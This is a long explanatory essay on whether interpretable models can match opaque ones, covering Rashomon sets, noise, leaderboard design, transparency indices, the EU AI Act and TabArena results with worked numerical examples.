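These examples could be lucky accidents. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a mathematical reason to expect more of them. Let F be a class of models and loss(f) the error of a model f on the data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best:

R(ε) = {f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best) + ε}

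The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If the ratio is 1%, one model in a hundred is nearly as good as the best. A higher ratio makes it more likely that one of the good models is simple.

Suppose a bank sorts 800 past borrowers into eight groups of 100 according to three yes/no facts, one of which is whether the borrower has ever missed a payment. In the four groups with a missed payment, the numbers of defaults were 80, 75, 70 and 45. In the other four, they were 20, 25, 30 and 55. A model predicts either default or repayment for each group, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible models.

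The best model predicts the more common outcome in every group. It is wrong about 20 + 25 + 30 + 45 = 120 borrowers in each half of the data, or 30% overall. The bank also considers a one-line rule, which predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment. This rule predicts the less common outcome in the groups with 45 and 55 defaults, so it makes ten more mistakes in each. It is wrong about 260 of the 800 borrowers, or 32.5%.

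Let ε be 3 percentage points, or 24 borrowers. Switching the prediction for either of those two mixed groups adds 10 mistakes, and switching it for any other group adds at least 40. The Rashomon set therefore has four members: the best model, the two models that switch one mixed group, and the one-line rule, which switches both. The ratio is 4/256, or 1.6%.

Now suppose everyone in each group had done what the majority of that group did. The best model is never wrong, and switching its prediction for any group adds 100 mistakes, or 12.5 points, so it is alone in its Rashomon set. The one-line rule has an error of 25%. The pattern is the same as before, but ignoring part of it now adds 25 points to the error instead of 2.5.

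A model can be harder to explain than to replace, as the same numbers show. Rudin and colleagues point out that a chosen model's outputs contain no noise, so a simpler imitation will generally miss some of them. The one-line rule disagrees with the best model about two of the eight groups, which contain a quarter of all borrowers, so it would be a poor explanation of that model. But it predicts defaults almost as well as the model does.

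I could have chosen numbers that favoured the complex model, so the case for simple models needs a more general argument.

Semenova and colleagues first treat the simple models as a random sample of the complex ones. If a share r of the complex models is near-optimal, the chance that k randomly drawn models include none of them is about (1 − r)^k. With 500 draws, that chance is 0.7% if r is 1% and 61% if r is 0.1%. Their full guarantee also accounts for chance variation in the data. To hold with 99% probability for a class of 100,000 complex models, it requires 526 simple models when r is 1% and 5,156 when r is 0.1%. They acknowledge that the example is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

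Instead of a random draw, a further theorem assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, and that models this close together differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K. If the Rashomon set contains four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, for example, each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four simple models.

The argument depends largely on the first assumption. If every complex model has a simple neighbour, so does the best one, and that neighbour's loss is at most loss(best) + Kδ. Finding out whether an eight-item points score comes that close to the best model of hospital deaths requires hospital data. Semenova and colleagues say that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. When several different algorithms score about the same on a dataset, as they did on FICO's, the Rashomon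 set is probably large and a simple model is worth searching for.

### Where noise comes in

Outcomes are noisy when people with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Semenova and other members of Rudin's group connect noise to simpler models in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). As Rudin and colleagues summarise the argument, noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to the next, so a flexible model fits accidents of its training data and does worse on new cases. The analyst sees this in cross-validation and moves to a simpler class of models, in which a larger fraction are near-optimal. The 2023 paper tested that last step on 19 datasets and found that this fraction, called the Rashomon ratio, fell as decision trees grew deeper and linear models more complex.

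The effect appears if the bank has records of only ten borrowers from each group. In a group where 55% default, repayers outnumber defaulters in about 26% of such samples and tie with them in another 23%. If the bank predicts the majority outcome in each sample and tosses a coin for ties, its group-by-group model will misclassify about 32.8% of new borrowers on average, slightly worse than the one-line rule's 32.5%. With 1,000 records per group, it would nearly always find the best prediction for each group, and its error would fall back to 30%. More data can therefore bring back an accuracy gap, though the noise keeps it small.

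The amount of noise also depends on what the bank records. If the bank also recorded a fourth fact that separated defaulters from repayers within the mixed groups, part of the noise would become a pattern that a flexible model could use.

The FICO models also show, as Breiman warned, that equally good models can differ on which variables matter. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the two-layer additive model's by only 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised logistic regression's loss by 23% and did not affect the additive model's. A rejected applicant could therefore get a different reason from each model, and perhaps a different decision, though the models are about equally accurate. Rudin and colleagues see this partly as an opportunity, because a lender can search among such models for the fairest one or the one that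 best fits expert knowledge. The applicant's result then depends partly on which model the lender chooses, and an interpretable model at least makes that choice visible.

### What the theory cannot promise

Rudin and colleagues note that a Rashomon set can be tiny when outcomes follow a complicated function exactly, with no noise. But the set can also be large when there is little noise. Almost every method accurately classifies the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST collection, because the digits differ so clearly from one another. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly says that a trade-off arises when no interpretable model belongs to the set of accurate ones, so that choosing an interpretable model means losing some accuracy.

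Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show why theory alone cannot say how high that price is. They don't define interpretability. They suppose that somebody has marked some models in a class H as interpretable, and call that subset H_I. A learned model's error on new cases has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class can achieve. Estimation error is the additional error that comes from using limited data to choose a model. Restricting the choice to the interpretable models, H_I, can never reduce approximation error, because the best model in a subset cannot beat the best in the whole class. It can reduce estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit.

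With ten records per group, the bank's group-by-group model has an approximation error of 30% and an estimation error of 2.8 points, for a total of 32.8%. The one-line rule has an approximation error of 32.5% and no estimation error, so it is slightly more accurate. With 1,000 records per group, the group-by-group model's estimation error almost vanishes, and the one-line rule is about 2.5 points less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues bound the estimation error by a quantity that grows with the square root of the ratio of the model class's flexibility to the number of training cases, so four times as many cases halve the bound. Depending on the data, requiring interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it.

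Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis does not support a general law that interpretable models are less accurate, or that they are always as accurate. A 2016 chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows performance falling steadily as models become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart is not based on data, and the analysis gives no reason to expect such a curve. Dziugaite and colleagues treat Semenova's result as one possible case, in which restricting the choice to interpretable models adds little approximation error and reduces estimation error enough to compensate. Their framework also holds the data fixed, so it leaves out the kind of improvement Rudin reports from the manhole project.

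Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with formulas of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", which a person can read easily. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate formula of this form. A computer can quickly learn an equivalent formula if it is allowed to join many conditions such as "A or C or E" with "and". With 30 inputs, each of which can appear as true or false, there are 60^3, or 216,000, possible conditions of that kind, so the resulting formula may be far too long to read.

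The computing times for CORELS and the FICO tree show that a problem that is hard in theory can be manageable in practice. But interpretable models require more than software. Rudin says that many organisations have no analysts trained to build them, and that experts in each field have to help decide what counts as interpretable there. She considers this effort a smaller burden than a flawed model when the stakes are high.

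### Is the claim too general?

Skeptric's blog post *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020) calls Rudin's essay with Radin "hyperbolic" for claiming that interpretable models always work as well as opaque ones, but adds that Rudin takes a more nuanced position in her teaching. She was also more careful in her 2019 essay, where she denied that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and claimed similar performance mainly for structured data with meaningful inputs.

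Some evidence does show a gap between interpretable and black-box models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison by Ulf Johansson and colleagues on 16 drug-research tasks. On average, random forests beat the main transparent method, Chipper, by less than 5% in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. The review calls the penalty limited, but an AUC gap close to 0.1 would be larger than the gap between the best and worst models in the FICO table. But the comparison dates from 2011, before CORELS and the other search algorithms that Rudin recommends, so it may understate what interpretable models can do now.

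Rudin has since been more specific about where she expects no gap. In 2024 she and her colleagues proposed interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, where outcomes are noisy and interpretable models have done well on similar problems. They allow exceptions when a model is always right, nobody needs a reason, or an interpretable model is impractical to build. They advise analysts to train opaque models first to learn what score is achievable, then try to match it with recent interpretable methods. A company could use this procedure to show that it had complied with Rudin's rule.

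In her 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin distinguished noisy problems from non-noisy ones and classed language and images as non-noisy. She writes that very complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and her theory explains why they can't.

That version of the claim is easier to test, but nobody can tell from a model's errors alone how much is noise and how much is a pattern the model missed. A bank that wrongly predicts a quarter of its defaults might have reached the limit of its data, or might need a better algorithm. Researchers can find out by testing the strongest interpretable and black-box models on the same data. Erickson and colleagues report that pretrained neural networks dominate the smaller tables on their leaderboard, which seems to contradict Rudin, but their Elo ratings do not measure the size of the winning margins.

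## The case for ranking on both score and inspectability

If a readable model is slightly less accurate than an opaque one, London would normally choose the opaque one, and Rudin's rule would permit it. On the third view, the choice should depend on how much accuracy a buyer would lose and how much inspectability they would gain by choosing the readable one, so a ranking should show both accuracy and inspectability.

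### What a leaderboard position leaves out

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) make the general argument about leaderboards for language software. They compare what moves a model up a leaderboard with what makes it useful, using the economic concept of utility, the benefit a person gets from a product.

Users benefit from any gain in a model's accuracy, but its leaderboard position improves only if it overtakes another model. In one example, a model that counts short word sequences is 78% accurate, a small neural network 81% and the best large model 92%. A lightweight model with 85% accuracy might suit many users, but developers have little incentive to build it when the attention goes to the top position. Most leaderboards also leave out what a model costs to run. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had the best results on several tasks, although most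 researchers could not reproduce it and could use it only through restricted access. Typical rankings also don't measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar data or whether it treats all groups of people equally well.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone, because users want different things. They want leaderboards to require figures for model size, speed and energy use, and to let each user weight these figures or filter out unsuitable models. Organisers could estimate the weights by asking, for example, how much a user would pay to cut a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds.

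Their argument extends to inspectability, though it is not among their examples. The developer of an opaque model loses little when a doctor can't check a prediction or a rejected applicant can't contest one. On the first view, any benefit from inspectability already shows in the count of mistakes. That is a good objection to a bonus for inspectability if the ranking is based on trials in which staff worked with each model, but a weaker one if it is based on AUC on old records, where inspection could not have helped.

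### Early rankings with several measures

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) turned the proposal into a working leaderboard that measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It tested fairness by making substitutions such as "Jamal" for "James" and checking whether the model's answer changed. It tested robustness the same way, using typing errors and paraphrases.

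To add these measures together, Ma and colleagues converted them all into points of performance. They sorted the models by performance, divided the difference in memory between each model and the next by their difference in performance, and averaged the results (ignoring minus signs). If the average was half a gigabyte per point, each gigabyte saved was worth two points. The overall score, or Dynascore, is

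sum over all measures of: weight × measure / exchange rate

By default, performance has a weight of one half and the other four measures have one eighth each. Under these weights, FastText, a small, fast model, ranked last of seven at judging whether a text was positive or negative. When Ma and colleagues moved some of the weight to speed and memory, it rose to third, although its accuracy was 53% and the leader's was 76%. The exchange rates also change whenever somebody adds a model to the list.

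*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, compared 30 language models on accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The HELM team chose these from a longer list of qualities of interest at AI conferences, keeping only those they could measure for every model from its inputs and outputs. They left out interpretability and explainability because they judged that measuring the first takes more access to the model, and that the second requires a model with a particular structure.

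So neither project measured inspectability. The standardised data needed to track explainability over time still does not exist, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field.

### Disclosure is not interpretability

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large models that people adapt to many uses) on how much they disclose. Companies could earn one point for each of 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was 41.

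The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025, made several of them harder to satisfy and added new companies. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

The indicators include the sources of training data, the water used in training, the pay of data workers and the terms of use. A few are closer to inspectability, such as those on the model's architecture, its weights and the text it produces before its answer. None measures whether a person can follow how the model gets from an input to an output, so a company could earn nearly full marks for a neural network whose workings nobody can understand. Anyone can follow the three rules for predicting arrest, even if their publisher says nothing about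 energy use or data workers.

Releasing a model's weights does not guarantee a high transparency score. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, yet the web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives them 32 and 26. Stanford HAI's report also covers a separate Openness Index in its chapter on responsible AI, but openness concerns what outsiders can obtain and use, not whether they can understand it.

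Disclosure can help people interpret a score. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model having seen the questions in training.

### Four ranking rules

Suppose a hospital has tested three models for predicting deaths and can rate each model's opacity from 0 (a doctor can follow the whole model) to 1 (a doctor can follow none of it). The numbers in this example are invented.

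| Model | AUC | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| A, boosted trees | 0.86 | 1 |
| B, explainable boosting machine | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| C, points score | 0.82 | 0 |

The hospital could rank the models in four ways.

The hospital can set a minimum requirement on one measure and rank by the other. It could remove every model with an opacity above 0.5, say, and rank the rest by AUC, which puts B first. With a limit of 0.1, only C remains. It could instead require an AUC of at least 0.84 and choose the most readable model that qualifies, which is again B. A fixed limit is easy to enforce, but a limit of 0.5 would exclude a model with an opacity of 0.51 even if its predictions were nearly perfect.

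A tie-break rule ranks the more readable model higher when two models' scores differ by less than the margin of error. This is close to Rudin's conditional ban. The result depends on the size of the test, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. If the margin is 0.05 with 1,000 patients, all three models tie and C wins. With 10,000 patients it is about 0.016, so only A and B tie and B wins. With 100,000 it is 0.005, so no models tie and A wins. A company selling a simple model would therefore benefit from a small test.

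The tie-break can also produce a cycle. With a margin of 0.035, B ties with A and wins on readability, C ties with B and wins on readability, but A beats C on AUC. The hospital can avoid this by comparing every model only with the top scorer. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) do this in *Lost in Aggregation*, where the joint winners on a given table are all the models that are not significantly worse than the best one. They acknowledge that a non-significant difference doesn't prove two models equal, since the test may have had too little data. The hospital could instead require evidence that the more readable model is at most, say, 0.01 worse, so that a small test would no longer help that model qualify as tied.

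**A weighted sum.** The hospital ranks the models by

score = AUC − λ × opacity

λ is the AUC it would give up to go from a completely opaque model to a completely readable one. At λ = 0.05, A scores 0.81, B 0.84 and C 0.82. B overtakes A at λ = 0.0125, where 0.86 − λ = 0.85 − 0.2λ, and C overtakes B at λ = 0.15, where 0.85 − 0.2λ = 0.82.

With a Pareto frontier, the hospital keeps every system that no other system beats on both AUC and opacity. A has the highest AUC, C has the lowest opacity, and B has a higher AUC than C and a lower opacity than A, so all three stay. A fourth model with an AUC of 0.84 and an opacity of 0.6 would drop out, because B is better on both. The frontier removes poor choices but doesn't pick a winner, and it removes fewer systems as the hospital adds more measures.

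| Rule | Setting | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | none | A |
| Minimum requirement | opacity at most 0.5 | B |
| | opacity at most 0.1 | C |
| Tie-break with the top scorer | margin 0.005 | A |
| | margin 0.016 | B |
| | margin 0.05 | C |
| Weighted sum | λ below 0.0125 | A |
| | λ between 0.0125 and 0.15 | B |
| | λ above 0.15 | C |
| Pareto frontier | none | A, B and C |

A weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable option. A model with an AUC of 0.83 and an opacity of 0.1 would be on the frontier, but it would beat B only if λ were above 0.2 and C only if λ were below 0.1. No weight could rank it first, even though a hospital that wanted the most accurate model with an opacity of at most 0.1 would choose it.

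### The law as a minimum requirement

The European Union's AI Act works like the first of these rules. It places duties on the providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn these duties into a checklist. Under Article 13, providers must give the organisations that use a system enough information to interpret its outputs. Articles 14 and 15 also require human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security. An employer in the EU would have to exclude a system that failed these requirements, however high its benchmark score.

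These duties don't apply yet. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 13 is less strict than Rudin's proposal. It requires that users can interpret a system's output, but not necessarily that they can follow every step of the calculation. It also sets no numerical limit, so nobody could tell from an opacity of 1 whether model A would pass.

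Punzi and colleagues expect the greatest difficulty when a company builds recruitment software on another firm's language model. The company must comply with the high-risk rules, but the other firm may keep the technical details secret. Older software that matches keywords is easier to audit, but it might miss an applicant who "ran a team" when the advertisement asks for "management experience". An employer who drops the language model to meet the transparency duty may lose some accuracy.

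### Can anyone measure opacity?

The example assumed that the hospital could put a number on opacity, but there is no agreed way to do so across different types of model. Researchers can count the items in a points score, the leaves of a decision tree or the curves of an EBM, but nobody knows how many curves are as hard to understand as a tree with ten leaves. None of these counts applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning, and researchers are developing separate measures of monitorability for it.

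The four rules need different levels of precision in their measurements. A tie-break and a Pareto frontier need only an order, in which C is more readable than B and B is more readable than A. A minimum requirement needs a cut-off that people can apply consistently. A weighted sum also depends on the distances between models. If the hospital rated B's opacity at 0.5 instead of 0.2, the frontier would stay the same, but B would come first in the weighted sum only for λ between 0.02 and 0.06.

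Another option is to measure what people can do with each model. The hospital could ask doctors to predict a model's output for new patients or find a planted error, and record how often they succeed. It could then compare a points score with a neural network that comes with explanations. But the results would depend on who took part, since a statistician might do well with a model that a nurse could not use, so a leaderboard would have to list the participants' backgrounds. Such tests are also much more expensive than computing an AUC.

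Ma and colleagues faced a similar problem with fairness. They knew that no single measure was best and that a poor one could give people false confidence, but decided that an imperfect measure was better than none. In their results, a baseline that always gives the most common answer scored 100 out of 100 for both fairness and robustness, because its answer never changes. The fairness score did little harm because a separate accuracy column showed how bad the baseline was. A model that predicts the average risk for every patient would do equally well on any measure of readability, so inspectability scores are also safer in a separate column than as part of a single total.

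### Who sets the weights?

Ranking by score alone is also a choice of λ, because it sets λ at zero. Opponents can still object that whoever chooses λ decides the winner. Stanford HAI says there is no framework for navigating the trade-offs between goals such as privacy, fairness, safety and accuracy, so an organiser has no standard value to adopt. The organiser could publish the values at which the order changes and let users decide. In the example, B comes first for any λ between 0.0125 and 0.15, so one hospital could value readability nearly twelve times as much as another and still choose the same model.

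Adjustable weights help only if people understand them. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public dashboard that rates AI models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks. A slider sets how far a model's capability counts against it:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

Suppose one model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 60 and 30. The first leads by 80 to 60 at w = 0, but the second leads by 65 to 57 at w = 0.5. In a survey of 21 users, 20 reported a good understanding of what the scores meant, 16 of how the weights affected them, and only 10 of what the scores did not represent. The users were volunteers judging their own understanding, so the true figures may be lower.

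It is also unclear how many people would use an inspectability column. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about language-model leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but treated them as a rough guide, and seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. When asked what was missing, seven wanted to see costs, and some asked for error rates, confidence intervals or information about who had built a model. The interviews support Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that users care about more than accuracy, but none of the reported requests was for inspectability. However, eight researchers choosing tools for their own work are a poor guide to what a hospital or court would want.

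### Gaming the measure

Once a measure affects a ranking, developers have a reason to improve the number without improving what it measures. If opacity were measured by counting a model's inputs, a company could merge twenty of them into one secret "risk index" and report a single input. A disclosure score might reward long documents that contain little useful information. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked more closely with the index team scored considerably higher, so the index partly reflects how much effort companies put into taking part.

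Accuracy scores can be gamed too. Seven of the eight researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed knew that developers could tune their models to fixed benchmarks. One cited Meta, which had tested many private versions of its Llama 4 model on a voting leaderboard and submitted one that differed from the public release. Gaming is therefore a reason to audit both columns, though inspectability is harder to audit without an agreed definition. Tests with readers would help, because a doctor who can't understand how the secret index was built will also struggle to predict what the model does when the index's ingredients change.

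### One position for many tasks

Even a ranking that shows both score and inspectability can mislead if it averages over too many tasks. Tschalzev and colleagues examined 27 models on the 51 tables behind *TabArena*'s ratings. They calculated that an imaginary model that came sixth on every table would rank first by Elo, while one that came first on more than half of the tables and last on the others would miss the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures. Nine of the real models were the sole winner on at least one table.

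Averages hide both good and bad results. When Emmerson and colleagues scored 18 models on their worst answer to each test item instead of the average, the scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

An overall rank can therefore hide the result that matters to a hospital that would prefer a readable model. An EBM could tie with the best opaque model on tables of patient records, lose badly on tables from other fields and end up in the middle of the list. If the organisers applied the tie-break to each table separately, the hospital could see whether it would lose any accuracy on data like its own by choosing the EBM.

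## Can interpretable models match opaque ones on tables of data?

Banks, hospitals and courts keep much of their information about people in tables, and Rudin claims mainly for this kind of data that interpretable models perform about as well as opaque ones. *TabArena* provides a test of that claim because it ranks the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an interpretable model, alongside the strongest opaque models. The EBM ranks far below the leaders, but on many individual tables its score is close to the best, so the answer depends on how large the differences are and on which tables they occur.

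### How TabArena compares the models

Erickson and colleagues looked through 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, artificial data, tables derived from images, and data unsuited to a random split, such as records that have to be predicted in time order. The remaining tables have between 500 and 250,000 training rows. The outcome is a category in 38 of them and a number in 13. The leaderboard uses AUC for yes/no outcomes, log loss for outcomes with more than two categories, and root mean squared error for numbers.

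Most models run with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives. For each choice of settings, the software splits the training rows into eight parts and trains eight copies of the model, holding out a different part each time to test that copy. The leaderboard can then list a model three times: with default settings, with the best settings found ("tuned"), and as a weighted combination of several versions with different settings ("tuned and ensembled").

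The comparison was fair to the EBM, whose developers supplied the range of settings to search. A small share of its runs exceeded the one-hour limit, which helped its results.

Its highest-rated entry is the combination, which is harder to read than one EBM. For a numerical outcome, the average of several EBMs is still a sum of curves, because averaging the predictions is the same as averaging the curves. This isn't true for a yes/no outcome if the software averages probabilities, as it normally does with this method. Suppose one EBM's total for a patient is 0, a probability of 50%, and another's is 4, a probability of 98%. The average probability is 74%, which corresponds to a total of about 1.05, whereas the average of the two totals is 2. A doctor could still read each EBM separately, but no single set of curves would add up to the combined prediction.

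### The EBM's place in the list

Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. These are some of its Elo ratings:

| Entry | Kind of model | All 51 tables | 38 with categories | 13 with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | pretrained network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 | pretrained network | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 |
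| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | boosted trees | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | additive model | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Random forest, default | many trees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2 are tabular foundation models, neural networks that their developers train in advance on many other tables. Developers often generate these tables artificially. A program draws a random diagram of causes and effects, generates a table from it, and hides some of the outcomes for the network to predict. Given a real table, the trained network reads the rows with known outcomes and predicts the rest in one pass, without further training. Cheng and colleagues' own model is fairly small, with about 29 million learned numbers.

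Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points. That gives it an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−703/400)), or about 98%, so it should score better on about 50 of the 51 tables. The EBM's rating drops only to 1,220 if it uses one tuned setting instead of the combination, so the version that is simpler to read ranks almost as high.

The order at the top changes quickly. Neuralk-AI, which sells such networks, reports in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) that a newer version of LimiX-2 led the official list on 16 November 2026. Its rating was about 1,998, against 1,971 for Kumo-Tabular, and the list had grown to 109 entries.

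Boosted trees, which were the usual choice for tables until recently, are also far behind the leader, Kumo-Tabular. It is 547 points ahead of LightGBM, a popular version of boosted trees. LightGBM is only 156 points ahead of the EBM, so the EBM should beat it on about three tables in ten. With default settings, the EBM (1,192) scores about the same as LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209), but well below CatBoost (1,361); the last two are also versions of boosted trees. A bank that uses LightGBM or XGBoost with default settings could switch to an EBM and expect to lose little on average, while one that uses CatBoost would lose more.

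The gap between the top models and the EBM is also new. RealMLP, a neural network trained separately on each table, led Erickson and colleagues' 2025 list with a rating of 1,569 to the EBM's 1,292, which implies that it would beat the EBM 83% of the time. In October 2026, RealMLP was only 221 points ahead of the EBM, but more than a dozen pretrained networks had overtaken RealMLP. Studies from before 2026 that found no gap may have been right about the opaque models available then.

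### From a rating to the size of the gap

A win rate of 98% shows how often Kumo-Tabular does better, but not by how much. Improvability comes closer to measuring that margin. It is the percentage by which a model's error would have to fall to match the best model's. In October 2026, average improvability over all 51 tables was 20.6% for the EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular.

Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.84 on a table of loans, so its error is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16. If its improvability is 20.6%, the best model's error is 20.6% lower, or 0.16 × 0.794 = 0.127, which gives an AUC of 0.873. The lender would gain 0.033 in AUC by switching to that model.

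The same percentage can mean very different gains in AUC. If the EBM's AUC were 0.70, the best model's would be 0.762, a gain of 0.062. If the EBM's were 0.99, the best model's would be 0.992, a gain of 0.002 that few users would notice.

A network that beats the EBM by a moderate amount on nearly every split gains an enormous lead in Elo. The ratings for numerical outcomes show this effect. The EBM trails the leader by 1,245 points on these outcomes, about twice its deficit of 627 on categorical ones, yet its improvability is lower, at 16.4% against 22.1%.

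The percentages also depend on which error is measured. If root mean squared error falls by 16.4%, mean squared error falls by about 30%, because 0.836² is about 0.70. Both figures are correct, but a buyer who sees only the first could think the readable model gives up much less accuracy than a buyer who sees only the second.

### Results on individual tables

Erickson and colleagues also list every model's score on each dataset. The next table compares the tuned and ensembled EBM with the best opaque model in 2025 on nine datasets with yes/no outcomes. The differences and percentages are calculated from the rounded scores.

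| What the models predict | EBM's AUC | Best opaque AUC | Difference | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a bank's sales call | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.003 | 1% |
| Default on a credit card | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.004 | 2% |
| Bad loan (credit-g) | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.009 | 4% |
| Purchase of an insurance policy | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Return of a blood donor | 0.743 | 0.756 | 0.013 | 5% |
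| Loss of a customer | 0.924 | 0.932 | 0.008 | 11% |
| Malicious Android app | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.002 | 13% |
| Response to a marketing campaign | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.013 | 14% |
| Satisfaction of an airline passenger | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.009 | 64% |

The EBM was no more than 0.013 behind on any of the nine tables. Its average improvability across them is 13%, or 7% without the airline table. The EBM trails by 0.009 on both the airline table and credit-g, but the airline gap is about fifteen times larger as a percentage because the EBM's error there was already so small.

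Some of these differences could be due to chance. On credit-g, scores vary by about 0.02 between splits, and the EBM did slightly better with its default settings (0.790) than after tuning and combining (0.787). But all the models were tested on the same splits, so a small difference between two of them can be more reliable than the variation in either score suggests. On a diabetes table, the EBM scored 0.840 and the best version of LightGBM scored 0.838, which is effectively a tie.

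The EBM is not always the best interpretable model either. On the blood donor table, logistic regression reached 0.755 and practically matched the best opaque model. On the customer loss table it reached only 0.816, more than 0.1 below the EBM, presumably because it misses effects that are nonlinear or depend on each other. A fair test would use the better of logistic regression and the EBM on each table, and also include small trees and points scores.

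These figures predate the latest pretrained networks. Between the 2025 and October 2026 lists, the EBM's average improvability rose from 14.4% to 20.6%, which implies that the best model's error fell by roughly 7%. If the error on credit-g fell by the same proportion, the best AUC would now be about 0.81 and the EBM would be 0.023 behind instead of 0.009. Neuralk-AI reports that its open model, Seldon, ranks first on credit-g, but a rank doesn't show whether the improvement was that large.

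For numerical outcomes, several of the gaps were already wide in 2025. All the opaque models in this table are neural networks:

| What the models predict | EBM's error | Opaque model's error | Improvability | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing section, in decibels | 1.94 | 1.07 (TabPFNv2) | 44% | 69% |
| Price of a diamond, in dollars | 612 | 514 (RealMLP) | 16% | 30% |
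| Activity of a drug molecule | 0.853 | 0.734 (ModernNCA) | 14% | 26% |
| Strength of concrete, in megapascals | 4.37 | 4.12 (TabPFNv2) | 6% | 11% |
| Toxicity of a chemical to fish | 0.898 | 0.859 (TabDPT) | 4% | 8% |

The last column helps to separate noise from pattern. One model's errors aren't enough to do this, but a more accurate second model sets an upper limit on the noise, because any model's squared error includes it. On the wing data, the EBM's squared error is 3.74 and TabPFNv2's is 1.15. Noise can therefore account for at most about 1.15 of the EBM's error, and the other 69% is pattern that the EBM missed.

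On the wing noise data, the EBM is less accurate than the best model, but it cuts linear regression's error of 4.74 decibels by well over half while remaining readable. An engineer who needs to know which design choices make a wing louder might prefer the EBM for its curves, unless they need the most accurate forecast.

### When the gap is small

Rudin expects interpretable models to keep up when outcomes are noisy, and simple arithmetic shows why noise makes a gap look small. Suppose the noise has a variance of N, and a readable model misses some pattern that adds M to its squared error. A perfect opaque model has a root mean squared error of √N, the readable model has √(N + M), and

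improvability = 1 − √(N / (N + M))

If M and N are both 1, the improvability is 29%, but if N rises to 9, it falls to 5%. The readable model misses the same pattern in both cases, but with more noise, that pattern accounts for a smaller share of the total error.

The nine yes/no tables support Rudin's claim that the gap is small where outcomes are noisy, but they don't show that noise is the reason. The gaps in AUC are similar on both kinds of table, from 0.003 to 0.013 on the five noisy ones, where even the best model's AUC is below 0.80, and from 0.002 to 0.013 on the other four. The EBM's improvability does differ, at most 5% on the noisy tables and at least 11% on the others, but this is partly because improvability is calculated by dividing by the error.

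An EBM adds up the effects of single inputs and some pairs, so it does well when inputs contribute more or less independently. In diamond prices, they probably don't. Suppose a two-carat stone costs three times as much as a one-carat stone, and a fine colour doubles the price at either weight. If an ordinary one-carat stone costs $2,000, the extra carat adds $4,000 and the fine colour adds $2,000. A model that sums these two effects prices a two-carat stone of fine colour at $8,000 instead of $12,000.

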